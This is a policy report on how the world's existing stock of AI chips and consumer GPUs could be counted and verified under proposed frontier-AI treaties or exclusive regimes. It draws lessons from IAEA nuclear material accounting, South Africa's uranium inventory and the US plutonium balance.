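# Accounting for the AI chips and consumer GPUs that already exist

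## Why the chips already sold are a separate problem

Accounting for existing AI chips means establishing how many of these specialized processors exist, who holds them and where they are. This matters for proposals that would let only an approved project develop frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models of the day. Frontier models have needed so much specialized hardware that a government that could locate it could, in principle, tell whether anyone was breaking the rule. But the hardware is already widespread. The five largest chip designers had shipped roughly 20 million AI chips by late 2025, according to *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026), an overview by Epoch AI, a research group that compiles data on the industry. Far more gaming cards can do the same arithmetic, though more slowly.

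### Chips, clusters and units

An AI chip, or AI accelerator, is a processor built to do many simple calculations at once. Examples include Nvidia's H100, Google's TPU, Amazon's Trainium and Huawei's Ascend. An AI model is a very large set of numbers called weights. Training repeatedly adjusts the weights using data, and inference runs the finished model to answer a query. AI chips suit both tasks because both mostly involve multiplying large tables of numbers.

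The size of a training run is its total number of arithmetic operations (FLOP), and a chip's speed is the number it performs per second (FLOP/s). One chip, or even ten, would be far too slow for the largest runs. The largest on record as of mid-2026, for xAI's model Grok 4, took about 5×10<sup>26</sup> FLOP by Epoch AI's estimate. An H100 can perform at most about 2×10<sup>15</sup> operations per second at 8-bit precision, and perhaps half that in practice. At that lower rate, one H100 would need about 16,000 years to complete the run, and a hundred thousand would need about two months if they lost no time to coordination.

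Chips training a model together each process a share of the data or hold a part of the model, and they must keep combining their results before any of them can go on. This takes very fast connections, and a set of chips connected this way is called a cluster. Inference can run on slower connections. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, suggest throttling the links between groups of chips so that a group could still answer text queries but could not efficiently join a large training run. They also expect better methods of distributed training to let many data centers act as one. Companies have so far trained frontier models on huge single-site clusters, but a group trying to hide its training might accept a slower, distributed setup.

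Counting chips one by one would treat a 2020 model and a 2025 model as equals, so most sources convert them to H100-equivalents (H100e). Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*, a public database, uses this formula:

H100e = number of chips × (the chip's peak 8-bit operations per second ÷ the H100's)

Google's TPUv7 performs about 2.3 times as many operations as an H100, so a million of them count as 2.3 million H100e. Epoch AI calls this figure an imperfect proxy because it is based on paper specifications. Other analysts could reasonably get a different number for the same chip by comparing chips at a different precision (halving the number of bits roughly doubles a chip's speed), multiplying operations by bit width, or considering memory and the links between chips.

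The choice of performance measure can greatly change how many H100 equivalents (H100e) a chip counts as. Nvidia designed the H20 for the Chinese market under US export rules and cut its peak arithmetic to about 15% of the H100's. But it kept the fast memory, and generating text depends heavily on how quickly a chip can read its memory. *The H20 Problem*, from the Washington think tank IFP, puts the H20 20% ahead of the H100 at inference. Analysts cited in Epoch AI's *Methodology* thought Nvidia shipped about a million H20s in 2024. Those chips come to roughly 150,000 H100e by peak arithmetic and 1.2 million by IFP's inference figure, an eightfold difference for the same number of chips.

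Even the growth rate depends on the measure used. Epoch AI's *AI chips*, a digest of its recent findings, reports that world capacity for running AI agents grew 4.6 times in a year on an index that includes memory and inter-chip links, but 2.6 times on 8-bit arithmetic alone. Peak arithmetic is a better guide to who could train a large model, while the broader index is a better guide to who could run one at scale. A regime meant to cover both training and running models would need to put its conversion rules in writing before counting starts.

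### Who would have to be convinced

Under an exclusive regime, only a sanctioned national or international project may develop frontier AI. Chips outside the project are a concern because somebody with enough of them could train a rival model. How good the accounting has to be and how much help the accountants can expect depend on who is in charge.

One possibility is a single dominant state. In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, Barnett and Scher (2025) describe a US National Project in which the US government races to build advanced AI and tries to establish unilateral control over its development worldwide. They consider this dangerous and rate its risk of war as high, but the idea has had some official support. In 2024, a congressional commission on China called for a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire human-level general AI (*Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project*,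 2025).

Under such a regime, the leading government mainly has to convince itself that the chips are accounted for. It can order domestic companies to report what they hold. Scher and Thiergart concede that domestic regulation might even be enough for a time, if export controls and tight security preserved the American lead. To track chips in other countries, the government would depend on sales records and intelligence, since a rival shut out of the project has little reason to open its data centers to inspectors.

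Belfield (2025), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, proposes a broader version in which the United States and its allies run the frontier project together. Only states with certified domestic regulation could import advanced chips. This gives countries that still need to buy chips a real incentive to regulate, but the incentive is much weaker for countries that already have enough.

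In a US-China agreement, each government has to convince the other that it is complying, and each has to assume that the other would use the full resources of a state if it cheated. So a declaration alone would do little to convince either side. Two proposals describe such an agreement in detail.

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit, drafted a treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. Under the treaty, a coalition led by the two countries would halt progress toward AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. The coalition would limit the size of training runs, restrict some research, and move every cluster above a set size (16 H100e in the draft) into monitored facilities.

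In *AI 2040: Plan A* (July 2026), the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, recommends a scenario in which action by the American and Chinese governments delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The blogger Scott Alexander, who wrote some of the scenario, explains in *Introducing Plan A* (Astral Codex Ten, 2026) that the two governments would take joint control of new chips, locate all existing ones, and send them all to data centers that each side can audit.

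MIRI's draft would permit no frontier project at all, and Plan A would leave several companies at work under a shared ceiling on capabilities, so neither is strictly an exclusive regime. Plan A's lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, told the 80,000 Hours Podcast that a monopoly on AI would be terrible (Rodriguez and Cox, 2026). Both plans still require confidence, as an exclusive regime would, that no large stock of chips sits outside the monitored sites.

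The third form is an international body. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) considers a single global project, with everyone else still restricted, as one way a halt could end. This would require perhaps unprecedented coordination, and the project could become powerful relative to any single member. The accounting has to satisfy every member state. Many have no satellites or large intelligence services to check the figures, so they would have to trust the body's inspectors. States that do have them would probably insist on using them too.

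### The flow and the stock

All three forms involve two different jobs. One is to record the flow of chips that factories will make from now on, and the other is to find the stock of chips that buyers already have.

Very few companies make new AI chips and the parts and tools they require. TSMC fabricates nearly all leading-edge AI chips, mostly in Taiwan. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make most of the high-bandwidth memory packaged with them, and ASML in the Netherlands is the only maker of the most advanced lithography machines. Belfield compares this favorably with nuclear technology, because each of the dual-use goods on the Nuclear Suppliers Group's control list has between 6 and 59 manufacturers, while many steps in the AI supply chain have one to three. Inspectors at a handful of plants could record each chip's identity as it left. Huawei's chips come from a separate manufacturing chain,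 which a US-China agreement could cover but a purely American regime could not.

Scher and Thiergart's general method is to locate chips at some starting point and then keep them under monitoring. For a new chip, that starting point is the day it is made. For a chip sold in 2023, somebody has to reconstruct where it went, and the maker's records may not show who ended up with it. Companies such as Dell and Supermicro build many of Nvidia's chips into servers and resell them. The eventual owner may then rent the servers out. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users* (2026) shows that Anthropic and OpenAI get most of their computing power from cloud companies. The buyer, owner and user of a chip can be three different firms in three different countries. Even the total number of chips sold is an estimate, because chip companies do not consistently disclose their sales.

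MIRI's draft has separate articles on gathering existing clusters into monitored facilities and on watching production, according to its *Summary* (May 2026). Alexander, summarizing Plan A, calls control of new supply easy and the hunt for existing chips "only slightly harder", on the grounds that giant data centers are hard to hide and customer records will lead to the rest. He is probably right about most of the world's computing power. The argument is weaker for the chips a violator would want, which are those bought through a front company or never listed under a true name in Nvidia's or TSMC's records.

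How much existing computing power has to be traced depends on when a register of new chips opens. Epoch AI estimates that the computing power sold each quarter has grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024. If the total grows at the same pace, around 60% of all the capacity ever sold was sold within the past twelve months. A register that opened a year before a regime took effect would therefore cover more than half of the stock when the regime began. Without a register, each year of delay multiplies the capacity to be traced by about 2.5.

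### Five parts of the stock

The stock divides roughly by how good a trail the chips have left.

- Large data centers hold most of it. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together had about 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, Epoch AI estimates. Kokotajlo puts the share in large sites that could readily be declared at about 99%. One of them, which Amazon built for Anthropic in New Carlisle, Indiana, has about 1.1 gigawatts of power capacity, and nobody can conceal that.
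- Small clusters belong to universities, startups and ordinary companies. Sixteen H100s, about what a well-funded university lab owns according to MIRI, cost around $500,000 in 2025. At about 1,000 watts a chip, and double that with cooling and other overheads, such a cluster draws some 32 kilowatts, which would not stand out in an office building.
- Smuggled chips have records that are false by design, because the paperwork names a buyer or a destination that is not the real one. Epoch AI estimates that between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100e reached China this way through the end of 2025.
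- Some chips were made outside any foreign sales record. Huawei's Ascend line, about 6% of AI chips in 2025, is the main case. A foreign government has no sales ledger it can demand, and Epoch AI has to build its own Huawei figures from the estimates of outside analysts.
- Consumer GPUs, the graphics cards sold for games and desktop work, are the most numerous and the weakest. Epoch AI leaves gaming cards out of its count. MIRI puts an H100 at 3 to 10 times the capacity of most consumer PC hardware, so on paper it takes somewhere between 48 and 160 such machines to match 16 H100s.

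The categories overlap. An inspector with a list of serial numbers could find a smuggled H100 in an afternoon if it were in a large, visible data center, but the same chip could stay lost for years in a rented back room.

Accounting for existing chips requires establishing how many there are, where they are, how many are missing, and whether the missing ones matter. The last question is the hardest to answer with a percentage. Plan A estimates that the two governments could track down 98.5% of existing chips. The world's stock passed 15 million H100e around the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer*, so the missing 1.5% would be about 225,000 H100e. xAI's Colossus 1, the largest AI data center in the world in February 2025, had about 200,000, by Epoch AI's figures. The missing chips would have surpassed it if they were in one building with fast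 links, but they would be far less useful for training a frontier model if they were spread over a few thousand back rooms.

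## How nuclear material is accounted for, and what carries over to chips

The closest precedent for counting chips across whole countries is the accounting of plutonium and enriched uranium, the materials used in nuclear bombs. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), an intergovernmental body, does this work in most of the world. Countries without nuclear weapons may keep nuclear material for power stations and research, as long as none of it goes into a weapon. In the IAEA's safeguards glossary, diversion includes any removal of material for weapons or "for purposes unknown", so inspectors can report a problem without first finding out where missing material went.

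### From the declaration to the balance

The state first declares all its nuclear material and where it is. Full accounting starts once uranium is pure enough for enrichment or for making fuel, so it doesn't cover ore. A state can also ask the IAEA to exempt small amounts, such as the few grams inside a measuring instrument. But the agreement still covers any material the state should have declared and didn't.

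The state and the IAEA then divide the nuclear sites into material balance areas. An area might be a whole reactor or one section of a factory. The operator must be able to measure all the nuclear material that enters or leaves the area and, from time to time, all the material inside it. The operator keeps a ledger for each area, and the state reports the figures to the IAEA.

Inspectors check the ledger against the material. They count containers, weigh some of them, take samples for laboratory analysis and measure the radiation from items they cannot open. The trade magazine Nuclear Engineering International explains that this accountancy is the basic check, and that it is complemented by containment and surveillance, which in practice means seals and cameras. An intact seal shows that nobody has opened a container since the last visit, so inspectors don't have to measure its contents again.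 Cameras record what moved while the inspectors were away.

At intervals, usually about once a year, the operator stops work, takes a full physical inventory and closes the balance. The result is the material unaccounted for (MUF):

MUF = beginning inventory + additions − removals − ending inventory

The first three terms give the book inventory, which is what should be there. The last is the physical inventory, which is what the operator found and the inspectors checked. For each area, the IAEA states the MUF and its limits of accuracy.

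Those limits matter because much of the material is liquid, powder or gas, and every weighing and every sample is slightly off. If the errors in the four terms are independent, their variances add:

σ²(MUF) = σ²(beginning) + σ²(additions) + σ²(removals) + σ²(ending)

The MUF of a plant that has diverted nothing will therefore scatter around zero. In some years it will be negative, meaning the plant appears to have more material than its books record.

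The IAEA judges whether a MUF is worrying by comparing it with a significant quantity, which is roughly enough material to make a bomb. A significant quantity is 8 kg of plutonium, or 25 kg of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium (HEU), which is uranium containing at least 20% uranium-235.

At a large plant, ordinary measurement error can be much bigger than one significant quantity. Suppose a plant extracts 8,000 kg of plutonium a year from spent reactor fuel, and the standard error of its annual balance is 1% of that, or 80 kg, which is ten significant quantities. To limit false alarms to one year in twenty, inspectors would have to ignore any material unaccounted for (MUF) below about 1.65 standard errors, or 132 kg. If a thief took exactly 132 kg, measurement error would push the MUF below that threshold about half the time. For a 95% chance of raising the alarm, the loss would have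 to be about 3.3 standard errors, or 264 kg, which is enough for 33 bombs.

Closing the balance every month would help inspectors detect a sudden theft. Monthly throughput would be 667 kg and the standard error 6.7 kg, so they could reliably detect a loss of about 22 kg, which is still nearly three significant quantities. Monthly balances would help less against a slow theft, because if a badly calibrated scale is off by the same 1% each month, the errors add up to the same 80 kg by the end of the year. This is one reason inspectors also use seals and cameras, which can show that nobody moved any material even when the scales are too imprecise to prove that none is missing.

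### The American plutonium gap

The United States has published a balance for its whole government plutonium stock. The U.S. Department of Energy's *The United States Plutonium Balance, 1944–2009* (2012) starts from zero in 1944, so it is one very long accounting period:

| | Tonnes of plutonium |
|---|---|
| Produced or received | 111.7 |
| Classified transactions and rounding | +0.1 |
| Removed (waste, nuclear tests, decay and so on) | −14.0 |
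| Physical inventory, September 2009 | −95.4 |
| Inventory difference (the American term for MUF) | 2.4 |

The gap is about 2% of everything the country produced or acquired. It is also 300 significant quantities.

The department does not think anyone stole it. *Plutonium Removals*, a chapter of its earlier accounts to 1994, attributes inventory differences to plutonium stuck in pipes and equipment, scrap too uneven to measure well, spills, rounding and similar causes. About 68% of the gap at that time dated from before the late 1960s, when instruments and calculations of how much plutonium a reactor had made were less accurate. The department also points out that the busiest sites had the largest differences, as one would expect from measurement error. This is weaker evidence, because theft might also be more likely at a busy site.

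Workers' later findings are more convincing. The gap was 2.8 tonnes in 1994. It fell by 0.4 tonnes because crews closing and cleaning out two old sites, Rocky Flats in Colorado and Hanford in Washington State, recovered plutonium that the books had counted as missing. Much of the rest is probably in the waste. The department's waste specialists estimate that its waste contains 9.7 tonnes, but the accounting ledger records only 7.8 tonnes as discarded. The 1.9-tonne difference would explain most of the gap.

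The Institute for Policy Studies' *Plutonium Wastes from the US Nuclear Weapons Complex* estimates that the weapons plants discarded about 12.7 tonnes of plutonium between 1944 and 2009, 4.9 tonnes more than the ledger shows as waste. That difference is about twice the missing amount, so if the estimate is right, the production records must also be too low.

A nonzero figure for material unaccounted for (MUF) does not prove diversion. But even when most of a gap has a good explanation, the rest could include a small theft, since 8 kg is only one three-hundredth of 2.4 tonnes. The Department of Energy acknowledges that it would not be prudent to dismiss this possibility. Its staff investigate each difference and check whether it coincides with a security breach, which the material balance alone cannot show.

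### Why the first inventory is the hardest

In a routine year, the beginning inventory is last year's ending inventory, which inspectors have already checked and partly sealed, so any new discrepancy must have arisen in the past twelve months. A first inventory has no such starting point. Inspectors can weigh what the state shows them, but they have to reconstruct how much the state ever made to judge whether it has shown them everything.

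The IAEA checks a state's declarations for correctness and completeness. In *The Path towards Strengthened Safeguards*, a series of recorded conversations from PNNL, an American national laboratory, former agency staff recall settling on that phrase in the office of Hans Blix, then the director general. Correctness meant that a state had what it said it had. Completeness meant that it had no other material or activities that it should have declared.

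The MUF formula covers only material recorded in the ledger, so a state's books can balance even if it has a secret plant. Iraq came close to building a bomb in the years before 1991 despite regular inspections, largely because inspectors concentrated on declared sites.

South Africa was the IAEA's most thorough test of completeness. It had secretly built six nuclear weapons and taken them apart before joining the Non-Proliferation Treaty in July 1991. That October it declared its nuclear material, including several hundred kilograms of HEU. Inspectors could easily weigh and sample the metal, but they also had to establish how much HEU the country's pilot enrichment plant had produced between the mid-1970s and 1990.

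An enrichment plant splits natural uranium into a small enriched product and a large depleted remainder, the tails. The uranium-235 that went in must equal the uranium-235 that came out in the two streams, apart from process losses. Cochran (1994), in *Highly Enriched Uranium Production for South African Nuclear Weapons*, worked through this balance from figures that South African officials had released and others that he obtained elsewhere. The tails weighed about 370,600 kg and contained on average 0.456% uranium-235, with a standard error of 0.071 percentage points. So they held about 1,690 kg of uranium-235, more than twice as much as the HEU did. The error in that figure was

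370,600 kg × 0.00071 ≈ 263 kg

or about 526 kg at two standard errors, which is 21 significant quantities. Cochran's best estimate was that the plant should have produced 758 kg of uranium-235 in HEU, give or take those 526 kg. A country could have hidden several bombs' worth of uranium inside that range.

The tails were hard to account for because they were nearly worthless. Stumpf (1995), who ran South Africa's Atomic Energy Corporation, explains that the staff had never mixed the contents of the tails cylinders evenly or analyzed them as accurately as inspectors later needed. They had measured the valuable HEU carefully but had kept no transfer records for the natural and depleted uranium that went into experimental weapons.

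In *South Africa's Nuclear Capabilities* (1992), the IAEA reported apparent discrepancies in the uranium-235 balances of both the pilot plant and a larger plant that made reactor fuel. It did not publish their size. South African officials said that the 526 kg error was more than five times the actual discrepancy, from which Cochran inferred a shortfall of roughly 88 to 105 kg. He estimated that this was enough for two more bombs of the simple type South Africa had built. The officials thought the missing uranium was in the tails. Cochran replied that a better measurement of the tails could just as easily increase the shortfall.

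The inspectors narrowed it by comparing the plant's daily operating records with its electricity use, shutdowns and registers of what went in and out. One of them recalls in the PNNL conversations that they recreated 15 years of operations with hand calculators. The FBI and agencies in other countries dated samples of the paper and ink to check that nobody had forged the records. The check was possible because the plant had kept its records much longer than the five years that safeguards rules required of South Africa.

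By September 1993, the IAEA had completed 22 missions and more than 150 inspections of individual sites. According to *The Denuclearization of Africa* (1993), further work had substantially reduced the pilot plant's discrepancy, and the IAEA found it "reasonable to conclude" that the declared HEU matched what the plant could have made. The fuel plant's discrepancy was still unresolved because the team had given it lower priority. Kelley (2023), who took part in the inspections, considers the material accounting complicated but well within the agency's ability.

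The IAEA later corrected South Africa's first declaration several times, as it had expected to, when officials rechecked data and operators made new measurements. According to *Highly Enriched Uranium Inventories in South Africa* (Albright, 2015), the two sides spent more years measuring traces of HEU in thousands of waste drums, which slightly raised the declared stock.

When the IAEA reported in 1992 that it had found no evidence of missing material, South Africa had not yet admitted to building any bombs. Inspectors had visited a metal building at Vastrap, in the Kalahari Desert, which officials described as an air force store and workshop. South Africa had drilled two shafts there for a nuclear test, and Stumpf mentions a corrugated-iron shed built over one of them in 1987, apparently the same building. The material accounts held up, but the inspectors did not get the full story of what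 the material had been for until President de Klerk told parliament in March 1993. One inspector later said that the agency would have had to raise the matter anyway, because South Africa had far more HEU than it could have needed for its research reactor.

South Africa was also about as cooperative as an inspected state is likely to be. It wanted inspectors to clear it, and offered visits "anywhere, any time, any place – within reason". A government hiding a reserve of chips from a rival would instead have reason to get rid of its records and dispute access.

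### Estimating a stock without an inventory

Outsiders can establish little about a country's nuclear material without any declaration, as in Russia's case. In 2009, Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces' *Consolidating fissile materials in Russia's nuclear complex* estimated that the country had about 950 tonnes of HEU and about 145 tonnes of weapon-grade plutonium, with an accuracy no better than ±30%, or ±285 tonnes for the HEU alone.

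The range has since narrowed but is still very large. A recent table from the Stockholm research institute SIPRI gives nearly all of Russia's HEU as 672 tonnes, plus or minus 120. If that uranium is about 90% uranium-235, the 120 tonnes come to more than 4,000 significant quantities. In its 2015 report, the International Panel on Fissile Materials, a group of independent experts, attributed the large uncertainty in its estimate of the world's HEU to the lack of official Russian information. Better scales would not reduce this uncertainty, because outsiders have no access to the uranium.

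By contrast, the International Panel on Fissile Materials' *The 2025 update on fissile material stocks* (2026) can list the declared civilian plutonium of Britain and France to the nearest tenth of a tonne, because both governments publish their figures. Those figures could be wrong by more than that, as the American balance shows, but they give anyone checking them a starting point. Outsiders trying to count Huawei's chips are in much the same position as those estimating Russia's uranium.

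### Are chips easier or harder?

Chips differ from nuclear material in ways that cut in both directions.

| | Nuclear material | Chips | For the accountant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Form | Often liquid, powder or gas | Separate objects, often with serial numbers | Easier |
| Origin | Uranium ore from many countries | A few factories | Easier |
| Lifetime | Thousands of years or more | Chips fail or fall out of date | Easier in time, but with more removals to record |
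| Physical signs | Radiation and traces that sampling can detect | No radiation; heat and power use only while running | Harder |
| Civilian use | Specialized and licensed | Ordinary business, research and games | Harder |
| Quantity | Tonnes, at a limited number of sites | Tens of millions, with many kinds of owner | Harder |
| Past controls | Decades of declarations and inspections in most countries | Sold without safeguards | Harder |

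The biggest advantage is that an inspector can count chips exactly. If a data center should have 10,000 chips and has 9,990, ten are missing, and measurement error can't explain the gap. A list of serial numbers shows which ten, and the owner may then be able to show that two went back under warranty and eight are in a storeroom. If 8 kg appears to be missing from 8 tonnes of dissolved plutonium, the gap could be measurement error, and an inspector can't identify which material is missing.

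But chips have other sources of error. A clerk can mistype a number, a reseller can split up a server, and a cheat can put a genuine label on a worthless board, so inspectors would have to verify identities as well as count. If the records were wrong for 1% of 20 million AI chips, investigators would have 200,000 chips to trace. Most of those cases would be innocent. As with MUF, a large number of unaccounted-for chips would not prove diversion, and someone diverting chips would try to make each loss look like a clerical mistake. Unlike with MUF, investigators can resolve the cases one at a time if they have the staff.

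Discarded chips could cause the same accounting problem as American plutonium waste. Companies scrap old or broken hardware, and few have had reason to record the serial number of every board they throw out, whereas plutonium accountants had a legal duty to track what they discarded. If someone crushed a chip in 2024 without recording it, an inspector could not tell from the books whether it was destroyed or hidden. South Africa's tails suggest that records will be worst for the cheapest items, such as old accelerators and gaming cards. A chip regime could require proof of destruction in future, but it could not create that proof for chips already in landfills.

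Checking completeness is much easier for chips because so few factories make them. In South Africa, the inspectors had to get the production history from the country they were checking. For an Nvidia chip that ended up in China, Nvidia and its Taiwanese manufacturer hold much of that history. A regime with access to their records could base its starting book inventory on what the factories shipped rather than on what holders declare. A hidden chip would then show up as a shortfall against that inventory. Resold chips would still be hard to trace and Huawei's chips hard to count, but the regime would have a better starting point than the IAEA usually does.

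Chips are easier than plutonium to count once inspectors have found them, but harder to find if the holder says nothing. In South Africa, inspectors took environmental samples in and around suspect buildings, because work with uranium can leave traces. GPUs leave no comparable traces in a room after they are removed. A running cluster gives off heat and draws power, but so does any other computer room, and chips in a crate do neither. Inspectors who found undeclared plutonium would already have strong evidence of a violation, whereas a few hundred undeclared GPUs could belong to a film studio that neglected to declare them.

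A chip regime could, however, tolerate much larger errors. One significant quantity of plutonium, roughly enough for one bomb, is about one part in 12,000 of the American stock. The 100,000 H100s that could repeat the largest known training run in about two months are one part in 150 of the world's 15 million H100e. Losing track of 2.5% of the plutonium would mean losing enough for about 300 bombs. The same share of the world's computing power would be enough for fewer than four clusters of 100,000 H100s, and only if one group could gather the chips and connect them. This greater tolerance for error will shrink if better algorithms let people do more with fewer chips, while the amount of plutonium needed for a bomb changes far less.

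### How far Baker's comparison reaches

*Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) is the fullest comparison of the two fields. It reviews how states have verified treaties on the spread of nuclear weapons, the size of arsenals and nuclear tests. The similarities with AI include the need to check companies as well as governments, protect secrets, outwit well-funded cheats and verify a whole country's inventory of items with peaceful uses. Baker considers the main difference political, since states have cared less about AI risks and would probably give up less to control them.

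The track record looks encouraging. The strongest widely used system in each of the three groups has no known major failure, and each detected the few known serious attempts to cheat. Weaker systems did worse. The older nonproliferation inspections concentrated on declared facilities and repeatedly missed undeclared ones, although other governments discovered those weapons programs, or the countries running them gave them up, before any of them produced a bomb. The record covers few attempts and leaves out any violations that nobody discovered. Still, it suggests that inspectors need the right to go beyond declared sites, and tips from national intelligence agencies about where to look.

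Baker concludes that, with enough preparation, the foreseeable problems of verifying AI treaties would be no worse than those nuclear inspectors have managed. The preparation is substantial because engineers would need affordable ways to check what chips are doing without exposing the owner's data or code, and governments would need to set up an initial inspection system that they could expand quickly. By Baker's rough calculation, inspecting data centers would cost about as much as nuclear inspections, or less.

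That conclusion applies better to future chips than to those already sold. Baker considers large-scale training on cutting-edge chips with built-in verification mechanisms. Most existing chips were not designed with such mechanisms, and no inspector recorded where they went. The cost estimate also assumes that ordinary commercial chips cannot be used to get around the rules, which is doubtful because gaming cards can do the same arithmetic. South Africa is the more relevant precedent for the existing stock, and the accounting there succeeded with a cooperative government, a single main plant and 15 years of paper records.

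Baker's advice to start with an incomplete system still makes sense for chips. Each of the strongest nuclear systems grew out of a weaker one, and American and Soviet inspectors checked intermediate-range missiles before their governments let them inspect long-range ones. An early chip system could begin by requiring makers, resellers and cloud companies to keep their sales, repair and disposal records, which would cost little compared with inspections. If the companies kept records for only five years, as safeguards rules required of South Africa, then in 2028 they could discard their records for chips sold in 2023.

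## Deciding which chips must be counted

A company ordered to keep its records on AI chips would first need to know which chips the order covers. No sharp technical line separates AI chips from other processors, so a regime has to choose one, which could be based on the chip, the cluster or the owner.

### Chip, cluster or owner

US export controls mostly judge one chip at a time. Their main measure is total processing performance (TPP):

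TPP = trillions of operations per second × bits per number

An H100 performs 989 trillion 16-bit operations per second, so its TPP is 15,824 (989 × 16). It performs about twice as many 8-bit operations, which gives about the same TPP. Another measure, performance density, divides TPP by the chip's area in square millimeters. This measure identifies small, efficient chips that a buyer could use in larger numbers.

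*Compute Forecast* (Dean, 2025) provides the projections behind AI 2027, a scenario of rapid AI progress. It counts a chip if its TPP is at least 4,000 and its density is at least 4. These thresholds are just below the values for Nvidia's A100, the leading chip of 2021, and roughly mean "at least a quarter as efficient as an H100". They exclude Nvidia's older V100, which has a TPP of about 2,000. Leaving out old chips is reasonable in a forecast because they add little to the total, but an inspector would still want to know if somebody had 5,000 of them.

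A per-chip rule is easy to apply because a seller can check the chip's data sheet, but designers can adjust chips to avoid it. The first US rule, in October 2022, restricted chips that had both fast arithmetic and fast links to other chips, so Nvidia sold China versions of the A100 and H100 with slower links. A year later the government dropped the link test and changed the performance limits. It also began requiring notice of exports just below the limit and exempted chips for consumer use, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *More Products and Countries Added to Export Restrictions on Advanced Chips*. Nvidia then designed the H20, with weak arithmetic and fast memory. By January 2026, the test for easier licensing to China included memory speed. ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau* gives the limits as a total processing performance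 (TPP) under 21,000 and memory bandwidth under 6,500 gigabytes per second.

Per-chip rules also ignore quantity. Under Dean's cut-off, an owner would have to register a single A100 but not a hall full of V100s. A cluster threshold fixes this by adding up the chips in one place, but someone can split a cluster in two to stay under it. An owner threshold deals with splitting by adding up all the chips a company holds, wherever they are, but it misses front companies and people who rent chips.

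The American rules had a gap for rented chips. Since 2009, the US government had held that selling computing power over the internet was not an export, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), so a Chinese company could rent chips abroad that it could not have bought without a license. A rule that took effect on November 19, 2026 combines a cluster test with an ownership test. Suppliers need a license if they know their chips will go into a data center providing more than 12 million TPP to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China or certain other countries, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Data centers that share work over a network count as one.

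Twelve million TPP is about 758 H100e. That is 47 times the limit in MIRI's draft treaty.

### MIRI's limits

Scher and colleagues apply their threshold to clusters of chips. A set of chips is covered if it has more than 16 H100e of computing power or more than 1,280 gigabytes of memory, the amount in 16 H100s. Chips belong to the same set if they are in the same place, if the links between their machines exceed 25 gigabits per second in total, or if they work on a job together. Three ordinary eight-chip H100 servers in one building would be over the limit.

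MIRI added the memory test later. The original definition was based only on computing power, and MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) explains that this made it too easy to train a model across many small, separate sets of chips. In simulations, the memory test nearly doubled the cost of such training and required five times as many sites, which gives people more chances to notice it.

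The treaty also limits training runs by size. Anyone planning a run above 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP would need advance approval and have to accept monitoring. Runs above 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP would be illegal, as would using more than 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP to train an existing model further.

The cluster limit follows from the training limits. At 8-bit precision and half of peak speed, 16 H100s would reach 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP in 7.3 days and 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP in two years. The owner of a small unregistered cluster could secretly do a run that should have been monitored, but would need years to do a prohibited one.

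These limits are far below those in existing law. According to *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, the first training threshold to take effect anywhere was in President Biden's 2023 executive order, which President Trump has since revoked. The European Union's AI Act sets extra duties for models trained with more than 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP, and a California law does so above 10<sup>26</sup>. MIRI would ban even some runs smaller than the one that produced DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model that took about 3×10<sup>24</sup> FLOP to train. A run at MIRI's limit would cost around a million dollars.

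MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* explains that MIRI would prefer to limit what models can do, but nobody can measure that until a model exists, and by then it may be too late. MIRI sets its thresholds in FLOP because FLOP can be estimated before training starts. Nobody knows how many FLOP a dangerous model would take, so MIRI chose a low threshold and describes even that as a gamble. MIRI also expected a year or two to pass before any treaty took effect, during which better methods would make a 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP model more capable.

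### The dispute over 16

One reader of the proposal objected that 16 is too low. The largest known run took 5×10<sup>26</sup> FLOP. At 16-bit precision and half of peak speed, 16 H100s would need

5×10<sup>26</sup> ÷ (0.5 × 16 × 10<sup>15</sup>) ≈ 6.25×10<sup>10</sup> seconds

or about 1,980 years. Models of that size had not caused a catastrophe, so the reader thought it would be enough to keep unregistered clusters about 50 years away from one. Allowing for a tenfold improvement in algorithms, that would permit clusters of 64 H100s.

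One reply to the 1,980-year estimate is that the treaty's limit is 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP, 500 times smaller than the limit used in the estimate, and that developers can now train at 8-bit precision, which is twice as fast. Those two changes reduce the estimate to two years. A cluster of 64 H100s could finish a prohibited run in six months.

Both calculations are right, and the disagreement is about which training run to prevent. MIRI wants to keep AI well below superintelligence without knowing where that threshold is. An exclusive regime mainly has to stop outsiders from matching the authorized project, so the reader's target is closer to what it needs, at least while the project's methods stay secret.

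A better objection to the limit of 16 is that inspectors may not be able to enforce it. Scher and colleagues expect clusters of 100,000 chips to be easy to find and clusters of 10,000 to be relatively easy. They are unsure about 1,000 and think finding clusters below 100 may be quite difficult. MIRI concedes that a cluster of 16 "probably isn't reliably monitorable", yet the draft allows for lowering the limit to 8 if 16 turns out to be too many.

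### A significant quantity for chips

Nuclear inspectors judge a loss by how many bombs it could make. The equivalent for chips is the number that could finish a training run of a given size in a given time:

number of chips = training FLOP ÷ (effective FLOP per second per chip × seconds available)

An H100 running at half of its 8-bit peak performs about 10<sup>15</sup> effective operations per second, or about 3.16×10<sup>22</sup> in a year (3.16×10<sup>7</sup> seconds). So a run of 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP in one year takes about 32 H100e, and a run of 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP in six months takes about 63,000.

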